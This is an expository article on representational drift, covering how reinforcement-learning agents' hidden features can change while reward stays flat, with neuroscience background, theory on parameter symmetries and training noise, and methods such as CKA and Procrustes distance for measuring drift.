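# Changes in reinforcement-learning agents' internal representations while reward stays stable

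## What it means for an agent's representations to drift

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Researchers usually follow training by plotting reward over time. The agent's internal representations can keep changing after this curve goes flat, even though a flat curve suggests that the agent has stopped changing.

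Most reinforcement-learning agents today contain a neural network, and training keeps altering the network's weights after the reward has levelled off. The network's representation of a given input, meaning the activity that input produces inside the network, can then change too. Experiments have shown that it can change substantially while reward stays flat. How much it changes, and whether the change matters, depends on the agent and on what one measures.

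### An agent in a small room

Picture a room of 25 squares, five by five, with an agent in the bottom-left corner and a goal in the top-right. At each step the agent moves one square up, down, left or right, and the episode ends at the goal. The *state* is the agent's situation, here simply the square it occupies. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each move in each state. The *reward* is 1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for every other move. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

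G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a shortest route of eight moves earns a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.478. A detour that makes the route twelve moves long reduces the return to 0.9¹¹, or about 0.314. *Regret* is the best attainable return minus the return the agent gets, so the detour has a regret of 0.164. A *value function* gives the expected return from each state. For an agent that always takes a shortest route, it equals 1 on a square next to the goal, 0.9 on a square two moves away, and so on.

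A lookup table could hold all this for 25 squares but not for every possible screen of a video game, so larger problems need a neural network. The input passes through layers of hidden units, whose activations are the *features*, or representation, φ(s) of the state s. A final layer, the *readout*, multiplies the features by a set of weights W to produce a score for each move, or an estimate of value. Training adjusts the features and the readout together, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other and leave the scores unchanged.

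Training methods differ in what the readout produces and how they correct it. Value-based methods such as DQN (deep Q-network) estimate the return from each available action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, whose value estimates help identify which actions turned out better than expected. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an actor-critic method that discourages large changes in action probabilities in any one round of updates. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which developers use mainly on language models, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their standard forms, none of these methods directly constrains the hidden features.

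### Drift, and what does not count as drift

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) extend it to artificial networks in *Learning continually with representational drift*. They define drift as change in the representation of a task without change in performance on that task. The change must also be cumulative, meaning the representation does not eventually return to where it began. They use "task" to mean a group of inputs that call for decisions, such as a set of images to classify or the locations in an environment.

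Drift is different from learning, forgetting and noise, though they can look similar. Learning and forgetting change performance along with the representation. Noise makes the representation fluctuate around a fixed average, and in a brain it can come from shifting attention or the randomness of synapses. Distinguishing drift from noise requires many snapshots, not just two. In an artificial agent, these are checkpoints, copies of the network saved at different points in training. Under drift, checkpoints tend to differ more the further apart they are in training.

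An agent's representations can also change because its environment does. If someone moves the goal to a different corner, the agent's features will probably change, but only because the task did. The inputs can also shift without anyone intervening. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the gaze of fourteen adults who looked at natural images in six sessions over two to four weeks. Participants' gaze patterns on the same image differed more between sessions that were further apart. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each image that a participant had not looked at and fed the results to an image-recognition network with fixed weights. Activity in all four of the layers they examined also differed more as the gap between sessions grew, even though the network itself had not changed.

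A reinforcement-learning agent's policy determines which states it visits. Comparing the average activity of an early and a late checkpoint, each on its own episodes, therefore mixes changes in the network with changes in its inputs. To separate the two, the experimenter shows every checkpoint the same fixed inputs, called *reference states*.

The definition is also ambiguous in a way that matters for agents. In words, van der Veldt and colleagues require stable performance, but their formal version also requires that the same inputs lead to the same outputs while the hidden activity differs. An earlier review, *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019), describes changes that occur "without obvious changes in behavior". For an image classifier that is nearly always right, these criteria are nearly equivalent because each image has one correct label.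 But the agent in the room can reach the goal in eight moves by seventy different routes, so it could switch between them, and thus change its actions, with no effect on its return.

### Where the idea comes from

Neuroscientists found drift by recording the same neurons over long periods. *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study, describes five mice that ran through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White or black walls at the start told the mouse whether to turn left or right at the end for a reward. After the mice had mastered the task, they performed it almost perfectly for about a month while the researchers imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that links what an animal sees to what it does. The region was involved in the task, since accuracy fell from about 85% to just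 above chance when the researchers suppressed activity centred on it in other mice.

On any single day, different neurons fired at different places along the maze, and together they covered its whole length. Over weeks, some neurons dropped out of this sequence and others joined it. To check whether the mice's movements could explain this change, the researchers fitted a model to each neuron that predicted its activity from running, position, cue and reward, then tested one day's model on other days. Only about 7% of neurons kept a consistent relationship to behaviour across gaps of 10 to 20 days. Yet the population as a whole looked much the same each day, and a decoder (a simple program that infers the type of trial from neural activity) performed about equally well throughout when refitted each day. The mice also performed well on the first few trials of each day, which counts against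 the idea that they forgot the task overnight and relearned it.

Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, reanalysed these recordings. They report that 60% of neurons with strong location tuning changed that tuning over two weeks, and 80% over 30 days. A single linear decoder fitted to several days could still recover the mouse's position, speed and heading, but significantly less well than decoders fitted to each day separately. Some of the drift therefore affected the directions of activity that a fixed readout relies on, and the brain would probably need to keep adjusting its readout to compensate.

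Drift on this scale is not universal. In *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues trained six rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. They recorded from the motor cortex in three rats and from the striatum, a deeper movement-related region, in the other three. Individual neurons kept very similar firing patterns for weeks. The similarity did decay slowly, with estimated time constants of 75 days in motor cortex and 103 days in striatum (both extrapolated beyond most of the recordings). Much of this decay seems to reflect changes in behaviour. The rats' forelimb movements shifted slightly over the weeks while their success at the task held steady, and neural activity changed more between days on which the movements changed more.

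### How much of it is artefact

Many researchers at first dismissed drift as experimental error. Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022) consider three versions of that objection in *Representational drift*. The first is that long recordings damage tissue. They reply that electrical and optical methods, which should do different kinds of damage, find similar rates of drift. The second is that experimenters lose track of which cell is which. However, some teams have checked every neuron by eye, and drift rates vary with how familiar a stimulus is, which misidentification would not obviously explain. The third is that the neurons follow some aspect of behaviour that nobody measured. The reply to this objection is weaker. Models with many behavioural variables still find drift, but Driscoll and colleagues concede that this confound is hard to rule out completely.

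The evidence on that last objection is mixed. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, found that a significant part of the apparent drift in mouse visual cortex came from changes in running and arousal. Mice whose behavioural state barely changed between two showings of the same film had fairly stable representations. However, the showings were little more than an hour apart, so the result is weaker evidence about changes over weeks.

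*Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (*Nature*, 2025) tested the longer timescale more tightly, using virtual reality to control what mice saw and smelled. Differences in the sensory environment or in behaviour did not detectably change the rate of drift. According to figures IFLScience quotes from the paper, of 391 place cells (neurons that fire at particular locations) on day 1, only 164 had the same place fields on day 5. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (Peters, Hope and colleagues, 2026) followed six mice for 47 days as a robotic headstage guided them around a figure-of-eight maze. The correlation in population activity between sessions fell from 0.47 for neighbouring sessions to 0.12 for the most distant pair. Removing the measured effects of behaviour slowed this decay only a little, raising its time constant from 9.5 sessions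 to 11.4. The conditions were not quite constant, though, because the reward moved from the left side to the right after the tenth session.

The measured time course of drift can depend on the software used to match cells across days. In *A comprehensive suite for extracting neuron signals across multiple sessions*, drift in the same data grew linearly with time under one matching program but followed an exponential course under the alternatives.

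It seems very likely that drift is real in some brain regions and that some published estimates of its size are too high. Opinion in the field has moved in a similar direction. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* describes a four-day meeting on drift with roughly 100 neuroscientists. Five initially voted that drift was largely an artefact or a product of poor analysis, and none definitively held that view by the end. People who attend such a meeting are not a random sample of the field, and the attendees still disagreed about what the term means.

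Some of these difficulties don't arise with artificial agents. An experimenter can read every hidden unit exactly, track each one across checkpoints, and present identical inputs each time. Behaviour, however, remains a confound almost as much as it is in animals. The causes of drift differ, because synapses in a brain turn over even without a learning signal, whereas an ordinary network's features for a given input stay the same once training stops. The animal findings therefore supply the concept of drift and a list of pitfalls, but very little evidence about how much any artificial agent drifts.

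### What can stay the same while the features change

Suppose the agent in the room always moves up the left wall and then along the top, visiting nine of the twenty-five squares. Its return depends only on its actions on those nine, so training could change its preferences on the other sixteen in any way without affecting the return, as long as the agent kept to its route. The agent could also switch to a route along the bottom and up the right wall, which would change its actions on squares it does visit but leave the return the same. A stable return is therefore a weak condition. Stable actions on every visited state are a stronger one, and in an unchanging environment they guarantee a stable return. Stable actions on all states are stronger still, but nobody can check them exhaustively beyond toy problems.

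In practice, "stable return" means only that researchers detected no change. Returns vary between episodes, and an average over a hundred episodes will not reveal a shift smaller than its sampling error. The average can also stay the same when the agent does worse from some starting positions and better from others.

*Behaviour-preserving drift* is a cumulative change in features that leaves the agent's actions the same in every state tested. Establishing it requires running a fixed set of reference states through a series of checkpoints and showing that the features differ more between checkpoints that are further apart in training, by more than noise would produce. The size of the difference depends on the similarity measure. It also requires comparing the agent's actions across a broad set of states, including some it does not normally reach. If the policy chooses actions randomly, this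 means comparing their probabilities, because the most likely action can stay the same while its probability drops from 90% to 40%. The claim is always provisional, since a wider test might reveal a state where the actions differ.

An *unseen policy change* is a change in what the agent would do that does not show up in its average return. The rats' shifting forelimb movements are a close animal counterpart. Evidence of such a change must show that two checkpoints with indistinguishable returns choose different actions in the same states. Measuring the features is not enough, because they can change without affecting the actions. Testing whether the change matters requires placing the agent where the difference has consequences, such as on one of the sixteen squares it never visits or behind a new wall that blocks its usual route.

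*Latent decline* is internal deterioration that does not yet lower return but may do so later. It is the hardest of the three to establish because it involves a prediction. An internal measure has to worsen while return is still flat, and then either return has to fall or the agent has to prove worse at learning something new. A single run like this is weak evidence, since many internal quantities change during training and it is easy to find one in hindsight that seems to explain the decline. Runs that show the same internal change but never collapse are evidence against using the measure as a warning sign. The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which researchers repair the internal fault in some runs but not in otherwise identical ones, and find that the repaired agents keep their return or their ability to learn.

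## Theory: why equal reward allows different representations

A reward curve estimates the agent's *expected return*, the average return over all the episodes its policy could produce. With θ standing for the network's weights, this is

J(θ) = Σ p(τ; θ) G(τ),

where the sum runs over possible episodes τ, and p(τ; θ) is the probability of each one under the current policy. A network can have millions of weights, but J is a single number. Holding J constant therefore imposes only one equation on millions of unknowns, which seems to leave enormous freedom. That count is misleading for an agent at its best, though, because the top of a landscape can be an isolated peak with every direction leading down. To show that a fully trained agent can still change, one has to find specific changes that leave J where it is.

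### Changes that leave every output the same

For example, four states could have two features each and a readout of (1, 2), so that a state's output is its first feature plus twice its second. Rotating all the features and the readout by 90 degrees changes the readout to (−2, 1).

| State | Features before | Output with readout (1, 2) | Features after | Output with readout (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
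| A | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| D | (0, −1) | −2 | (1, 0) | −2 |

Every state has new features, but the outputs are the same because the readout changed too. With the old readout of (1, 2), the rotated features would give 2, −1, −2 and 1, which is wrong for all four states. The two representations are identical under a similarity measure that ignores rotation, but they differ when compared unit by unit.

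The same trick works for any invertible matrix Q, including one that stretches or skews the features. If the features become Qφ(s) and the readout becomes WQ⁻¹, the output is still WQ⁻¹Qφ(s) = Wφ(s). But the layers below must be able to produce Qφ(s). Linear layers always can, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists every invertible matrix as a symmetry of a linear network. Most agents use nonlinear units, commonly the ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU layer could not produce the features in the table because some of them are negative.

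*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the two ways that remain to change a ReLU layer without changing the network's output at all. Units can swap places, along with their connections. A unit's incoming weights and bias can also be multiplied by any positive factor if its outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. For example, a unit with an activation of 6 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 contributes 3 to the output. Doubling its incoming weights and bias raises the activation to 12, and halving its outgoing weight keeps the contribution at 3. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines such a symmetry as a change of parameters that gives the same function for all inputs. This is a much stronger condition than constant return, because the outputs must match even in states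 the agent has never encountered.

The readout also leaves some directions in feature space unused. If a layer of 512 features feeds four action scores, the features can move in at least 508 independent directions without changing any score. Some changes to the scores leave behavior unchanged as well. If a policy turns scores into probabilities with the usual softmax, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action behaves the same way as long as that action still scores highest.

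Weights can also change without changing the features. Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *Stability through plasticity*, distinguish such changes from drift in a model of a brain circuit with a fixed readout. Some weight changes leave the input to each neuron the same, while others change the input to a silent or saturated neuron without affecting its activity. In their model, a weight change counts as drift only if it alters the activity while preserving the readout. Measuring how far an agent's weights have moved is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its features.

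### Changes in action that the average hides

The seventy shortest routes through the five-by-five room all earn the same return. Suppose the agent's first move is up with probability p and right otherwise, and it takes a shortest route from there either way. Its expected return is

p × 0.9⁷ + (1 − p) × 0.9⁷ = 0.9⁷,

whatever the value of p. The slope of the return with respect to p is exactly zero, so the reward gives training no reason to prefer one value, or to restore p if something shifts it. An agent that always takes its highest-scoring action is especially sensitive here, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can reverse its choice.

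Actions can also differ in value but barely affect mean return, because each state counts only as often as the agent visits it. Suppose an update introduces a fault that costs 1 point in one episode out of every 1,000. Mean return falls by 0.001. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of n episodes has a standard error of 0.5/√n, so it takes a million episodes for the fall to equal two standard errors. Even with that many episodes and a perfectly known baseline, a test with a threshold of two standard errors would miss the fault about half the time. An experimenter who started the agent in the state where the fault occurs would probably notice the loss within a few episodes.

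Like the observer, the training process gets very little data from the rare state, so updates seldom correct the policy there. Meanwhile, updates for common states keep changing weights that the policy also uses in the rare state. Training never directly corrects the policy in states the agent doesn't visit, and the agent might even pursue the wrong goal if its surroundings changed (goal misgeneralization).

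### Noise and the random walk

Even when equal reward allows a representation to change, something has to move the weights. Noise in training can do this, because each update is based on a small random sample of experience. The noise causes drift only in directions where nothing pulls the weights back. Suppose it shifts a weight by 0.001 in a random direction at each update. With nothing pulling the weight back, the shifts partly cancel, but after a million updates the weight will typically be 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1 away from where it began. If each update also undid 1% of the displacement, the weight would typically stay within about 0.007 of its starting point, however long training went on.

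The weights of real networks do keep moving. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) describes experiments that resumed the training of convolutional networks after their performance had converged. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method of updating weights from random samples.) Across a variety of architectures, the weights moved at every step and kept travelling away from their starting point. This movement was a form of anomalous diffusion, meaning that distance did not grow with the square root of time as it does in an ordinary random walk.

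Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, derived the effect on the features for a network simple enough to solve on paper. It has two linear layers and learns to reproduce its input from one random sample at a time. Training includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Any invertible Q would preserve the outputs, but weight decay rules out those that increase the penalty, which leaves rotations and reflections. The best solutions then form a continuous surface in the space of weights. When noise moves the weights off this surface, the gradient pushes them back. The gradient doesn't oppose movement along the surface, so noise makes the weights drift along it, and the hidden representations of all inputs slowly rotate together.

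For inputs made of n independent standard normal variables, the rate at which a representation diffuses per update is

D = η³λ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / [16(1 − λ)],

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. Doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times as fast. The dependence is this steep because a network exactly on the surface feels no sideways push. Noise has to displace it first, and only then can later samples move it along. The formula also gives no drift when λ is zero. Weight decay stops this network from fitting its samples perfectly, and the remaining errors are what make the updates noisy. Simulations with more than 10,000 copies of the network matched the theory closely.

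Drift also depends on how often each input appears in training. When one input makes up half of all samples, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's formulas for large n predict that its representation drifts at about 46% of the rate for other inputs. If this carried over to agents, features for rarely visited states, where faults are hardest to notice, would drift faster than features for common ones. This is an extrapolation, because an agent's visits to states are not independent random samples.

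Inputs that have no bearing on the task can contribute as well. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, analysed several networks that learn to suppress part of their input. In a two-layer supervised network with k relevant input dimensions of variance 1 and m irrelevant ones of variance v, the drift rate is proportional to

(k − 1)(k + 2 + mv/2).

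Adding a hundred irrelevant dimensions, at a tenth of the variance, to ten relevant ones raises drift by about 40%. The irrelevant inputs do not affect the network's output, but individual samples that contain them still disturb the weights. A small nonlinear network trained to output a position on a ring showed the same tendency in simulation. Video games and camera images contain much detail that does not affect reward, so this source of drift is plausible in agents too.

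In both analyses, the only noise comes from sampling. Qin, Farashahi and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated drift of receptive fields in Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network models*, instead added random noise to every update of a brain-inspired network. The network's objective depends only on how similar its responses to different inputs are to one another, and rotating all the responses together doesn't change those similarities. In one simulation with three output units, the response to a given input changed substantially over 50,000 steps while the pattern of similarities stayed almost identical. Qin and colleagues then restricted the units to non-negative activity, which prevents the responses from rotating freely but still lets units swap roles. Individual units still drifted, so drift does not require the full rotational freedom of a linear network. Each unit gradually came to respond to different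 positions on a ring, while the population continued to cover the whole ring.

### When drift has a direction

Many training methods favour some solutions over others even when their loss is the same, so movement among equally good solutions is not always a random walk. Weight decay does this by explicitly penalizing large weights. *Implicit regularization* has a similar effect without an explicit penalty, because of how noise interacts with the shape of the loss.

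Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, explain it with the two-weight loss L = (xy)². The loss is zero everywhere on the line y = 0, so all values of x on that line are equally good. If the network is at x = 10 and noise moves y to 0.1, the gradient pulls y toward zero with a strength of 2x²y = 20 and x toward zero with a strength of 2xy² = 0.2. If the noise had moved y to −0.1, the pull on y would have reversed, but the pull on x would have been the same. Over many updates, the changes in y cancel and the small changes in x add up, so x slowly shrinks toward values where errors in y raise the loss less. Even a weak pull can matter, because by the earlier arithmetic, a steady push of one millionth per update would move a weight as far in a million updates as random steps a thousand times larger.

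Ratzon and colleagues trained a one-layer network to predict what an agent moving along a corridor would see next. The loss fell quickly and then stayed level, but over a much longer period fewer hidden units remained active, and the active ones became more informative about position. They ran 1,151 further simulations with different tasks, learning rules and types of noise, and all but a negligible few showed fast learning followed by slow directed change. The directed change eventually ends, leaving a random walk. Plain gradient descent without noise produced no change after convergence. Adam, the optimizer most deep reinforcement-learning agents use, continued to silence units without added noise, possibly because the way it rescales updates acts as noise near a solution.

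When Ratzon and colleagues added noise to the training targets instead of the weights, activity became sparser but fewer units shut down completely. The random returns an agent learns from resemble noisy targets more than noisy weights, so a drifting agent may not lose units at the rate their main simulations suggest.

Natrajan and Fitzgerald find a trend toward sparse activity for a different reason. A silent unit stays silent over a wide range of input weights, whereas an active unit needs specific weights to produce a given activity. In their main model, solutions with many silent or saturated units therefore occupy more of the solution space, and a random walk tends to end up among them. These solutions tolerate noise in the weights better. They also make further learning harder, because a small change to a silent unit's weights doesn't affect the output and so gives no information about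 how to improve. Directed drift could make an agent more robust at its current task and slower to learn the next one while its return stays the same.

### From supervised networks to agents

These analyses mostly concern networks that learn from fixed examples or compress their inputs. Kappel, Legenstein and colleagues (2018) studied learning from reward in *A Dynamic Connectome Supports the Emergence of Stable Computational Function*. Their model of a brain circuit adjusts its connections to increase expected reward, with constant random noise and a bias toward sparse connections. They prove that such a system keeps sampling different sets of connections instead of settling on one, and spends more time on sets that are sparser and earn more reward.

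In one simulation by Kappel and colleagues, 200 input neurons had to send each of two activity patterns to the correct group of output neurons. After three simulated hours, the circuit earned about 82% of the maximum reward. It stayed at that level while its connections kept changing at more than 80% of their peak speed. A single direction in the space of connections accounted for over 99.9% of the variation in reward, and most of the later movement was in other directions. This is the closest theoretical match to an agent on a plateau, but it is limited evidence because they deliberately added noise to mimic the constant turnover of synapses, and they measured connections more than representations.

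Stable performance in these models depends on continued learning. When Kappel and colleagues switched off the reward in a second simulation but left the noise on, the circuit began to forget its task after about six simulated days. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes a similar test in which the readout was frozen while the hidden weights drifted without a learning signal. Performance degraded significantly, but it stayed good in a network whose layers all kept training. An agent with drifting features can therefore maintain its return only if training keeps correcting the readout, or if the features drift only in directions the readout doesn't use.

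The theory relies mainly on redundancy and noise, and both extend easily to reinforcement learning. Agents have at least as many equivalent solutions as supervised networks, because besides the redundancy inside the network, their policies can differ in unvisited states or among equally good actions without changing the reward. Their updates are probably noisier too, since actions, rewards and the choice of stored experience can all be random. Random rewards keep an agent's updates from vanishing even without weight decay.

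Assuming a fixed stream of data is much less safe in reinforcement learning. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, for instance, assume that samples come independently from one distribution, but an agent that changes its policy also changes which states it visits. In value-based methods, the training targets also change, because the network computes them partly from its own estimates. These changes could cause a different kind of drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues suggest that learning something new can disturb an old representation, and that the brain may then restore performance without restoring the original representation. An agent whose experience keeps shifting might go through this process many times.

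Value-based updates also don't follow the gradient of any single fixed loss, so the picture of a valley with a flat floor is only an approximation. This seems a smaller problem, because Pashakhanloo (2025) derived drift for one learning rule that also lacks such a loss. A larger problem is that the theory assumes the network starts at or near its optimum, and a flat reward curve can't establish that it does. An agent may be stuck well below its best performance while its features slowly improve, leading to a later jump in reward. A researcher who stopped observing before the jump could easily mistake that slow learning for drift.

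### When the updates should stop

Some agents' representations should stop changing altogether. Nothing in the five-by-five room is random, so if a DQN agent's value estimates were exact, every estimate would equal its target, and the errors and updates would all be zero. If the goal instead gave a reward of 0 or 2 at random, the correct estimate for the final move would be 1, and each visit would produce an error of plus or minus 1 however long the agent trained.

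GRPO has a stopping condition of its own. It compares answer i with the rest of its group through the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards).

If every answer earns the same reward, the formula becomes 0/0, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set the advantages to zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, this happens when the answers are all right or all wrong. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *ExTra* that the reward-driven part of the gradient is then zero whatever the network's weights. Only other influences can then change those weights, such as weight decay, leftover optimizer momentum, or a penalty for departing from a reference model.

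A flat average reward is a much weaker condition than equal rewards within every group. Suppose a model samples six answers per prompt, and each answer is correct 99% of the time. About 94% of groups are entirely correct and give no signal, but in a batch of 512 prompts, about 30 groups contain a mistake. In a group with five right answers and one wrong one, the wrong answer has an advantage of about −2.2 and each right answer about +0.45. Dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps these updates from shrinking as mistakes become rare. A model whose accuracy stays at 60% gets a signal from nearly every group.

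Some algorithms keep changing an agent even when all its actions earn equal reward. REINFORCE, the classical policy-gradient method, estimates the gradient directly from sampled episodes. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that these estimates can have high variance. In its simplest form, REINFORCE makes each sampled action more likely in proportion to the return that followed. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability and both always earn 1. Whichever it takes, the update raises that action's score by half the learning rate and lowers the other's by the same amount. These changes average to zero, but each one still shifts the agent's preference, which therefore takes a random walk. The steps shrink as the preference grows stronger, so the agent tends to spend long periods favouring one action, even though both earn the same return. Subtracting a *baseline*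 of 1, the expected return, from each return would make every update zero.

PPO and other actor-critic methods use the critic's estimate as a baseline, so the size of the actor's updates depends on the critic's accuracy. Errors in the critic's estimates can change the actor even when all actions earn the same reward. If the actor and critic share hidden layers, training the critic also changes the actor's features directly.

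Depending on the algorithm and the rewards, theory predicts anything from no movement on a plateau to an endless random walk, and none of these analyses gives a rate for a deep agent. They show that representations can drift under a constant return, but not that this drift is common or harmful. The sparser features that directed drift favours might either protect an agent or hold it back.

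## How changes in representations are measured

Theory does not predict how fast a deep agent's representations drift, so researchers measure it. They save checkpoints while reward is stable, show each one the same inputs, record the activity of a hidden layer, and compare the recordings. The hard parts are choosing the inputs and the comparison method, and deciding how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

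Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, followed this procedure with supervised networks. They trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in succession, mixing in stored examples of earlier tasks to prevent forgetting. After each task, they saved a checkpoint and gave it the same held-out trials from the first task. They plotted the similarity between checkpoints against the number of tasks separating them. The average correlation fell steadily, to 0.59 at the widest separation, which indicates drift rather than noise. Accuracy on almost every earlier task stayed at 95% or more. Si and Qin trained ten networks per condition, so the result does not depend on a single run.

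### Choosing the reference states

Without fixed reference states, a change of route can look like a change in the network. Suppose the agent in the five-by-five room has a hidden unit whose activation equals the agent's row, counted from the bottom. On the route up the left wall and along the top, the unit's average activation over the nine squares is about 3.9. If the agent switches to the route along the bottom and up the right wall, the average falls to about 2.1, even though the unit responds to every square as before.

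An experimenter can separate changes in the network from changes in the agent's behaviour by running both the early and the late network on the states that each agent visited. Comparing the two networks on the same states isolates the change in the network, and comparing one network's representations across the two sets of states isolates the effect of the change in behaviour.

A good reference set includes states from the agent's usual route, states that other checkpoints visited, states reached by random actions, and some that the agent rarely or never sees. Reporting these groups separately helps, since a large change in a few rare states is hard to see in an overall average.

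The set also has to be large. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), scores from most versions of CKA, a common similarity measure, stabilized at about 10,000 images, but a version that emphasizes fine local detail needed 30,000. Consecutive frames of a video game are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames probably carry much less information than 10,000 separate images.

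Even when the reference states are fixed, the network's input can change, because many agents rescale their observations using a running average that is updated during training. Si and Qin avoided a similar problem in their image networks by replacing batch normalization, which stores statistics from past training data, with a method that treats each image separately. An agent with memory must also be given the same history before each reference state, and a language model must be given the same text, because its own answers change as it trains.

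### Comparing two sets of features

Let X hold the recordings from one checkpoint, with a row for each reference state and a column for each hidden unit, and let Y hold those from another. The *same-input cosine* compares the two rows xᵢ and yᵢ that belong to the same state:

cos(xᵢ, yᵢ) = xᵢ·yᵢ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖).

Cosine similarity, averaged over states, shows whether the feature vectors still point in the same directions and ignores changes in their length. Unrelated features can score above zero. For example, two unrelated wide ReLU layers with normally distributed inputs have a cosine similarity of about 0.32, because ReLU activations are never negative.

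*Per-unit correlation* compares columns instead:

rⱼ = corr(column j of X, column j of Y).

It is unaffected by changes in a unit's baseline or gain, including the rescaling of a ReLU unit that the next layer can undo. Like the cosine, it compares each unit only with itself, so if two units swap roles, both appear to have changed.

A *representational similarity matrix* lets researchers compare checkpoints without matching their units. Each checkpoint's matrix is K = XXᵀ, where the entry for states i and j, xᵢ·xⱼ, measures how similar the checkpoint's responses to those two states are. Rotating the features or swapping units doesn't change any entry.

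*Linear CKA* (centered kernel alignment) reduces the comparison of two such tables to one number. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks. After subtracting each unit's mean,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two tables match up to an overall scale, and 0 if no unit in one checkpoint is correlated with any unit in the other.

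*Procrustes distance* rotates one set of features to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. Its square is

min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where R can be any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If X and Y are first scaled to length 1, the result lies between 0 and 2. Like CKA, it then ignores rotation and overall scale.

These measures can disagree completely. In the earlier example of four states whose features rotate by 90 degrees, state A moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the cosine similarity between its old and new features is 0. The same is true of the other three states. The first unit's activations across the four states change from 1, 0, −1, 0 to 0, −1, 0, 1, and the correlation between old and new activations is 0 for both units. But A and C are still opposites, and B is still at right angles to both. The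 similarity matrix is identical, CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. Cosine similarity and unit correlation are the relevant measures if the readout stays fixed, and the others are relevant if it can rotate along with the features.

Some changes that a readout could undo still affect CKA. If the second feature in that example becomes ten times larger and its readout weight ten times smaller, all outputs stay the same, but CKA falls to 0.71. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately. They proved that a measure that stayed the same under every invertible change could not distinguish between representations with at least as many independent directions as there are inputs. They also argue that the scale of a feature matters because it affects how a network learns.

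### A change that CKA misses

Suppose a layer has two independent features with variances of 100 and 1, and the agent turns left or right according to the sign of the second. By a later checkpoint, an unrelated feature with the same variance has replaced the second one. The first feature still matches itself, and the second matches nothing, so

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999.

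If the readout has not changed, the agent's output now differs from its earlier output in about half of all states. The squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2 × 100/101, or about 0.02, which is 1% of its range. That is a hundred times the proportional change in CKA but still easy to overlook. Per-unit correlation would clearly show the change if each feature had its own unit, but if both features were spread over many units, the larger one would dominate this measure too.

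Rescaling the two features to equal variance before the comparison would lower CKA to 0.5, but in a real layer it would also magnify small fluctuations that have no effect.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived the general rule that CKA's sensitivity to a feature grows with the square of the feature's variance, while that of a Procrustes-based score grows in proportion to the variance. They also adjusted random noise to make it as similar as possible to recordings from monkeys' brains by each measure. On one dataset, even when the adjusted noise had a CKA score close to 1, a decoder recovered the task information from it less accurately than from the real recordings. They found no threshold for a "good" score that held across measures and datasets.

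### Tests of CKA's reliability

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity measures detect a loss of useful information. They deleted principal components (the independent directions of variation) from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between networks trained from different random starting points. CKA did not reach that threshold until 97% of the components were removed, when the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the features had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Procrustes distance reached it when about 85% were removed and accuracy was 70%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) describes a similar test on an image network, in which CKA detected the change only after 99% of components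 were removed, on average.

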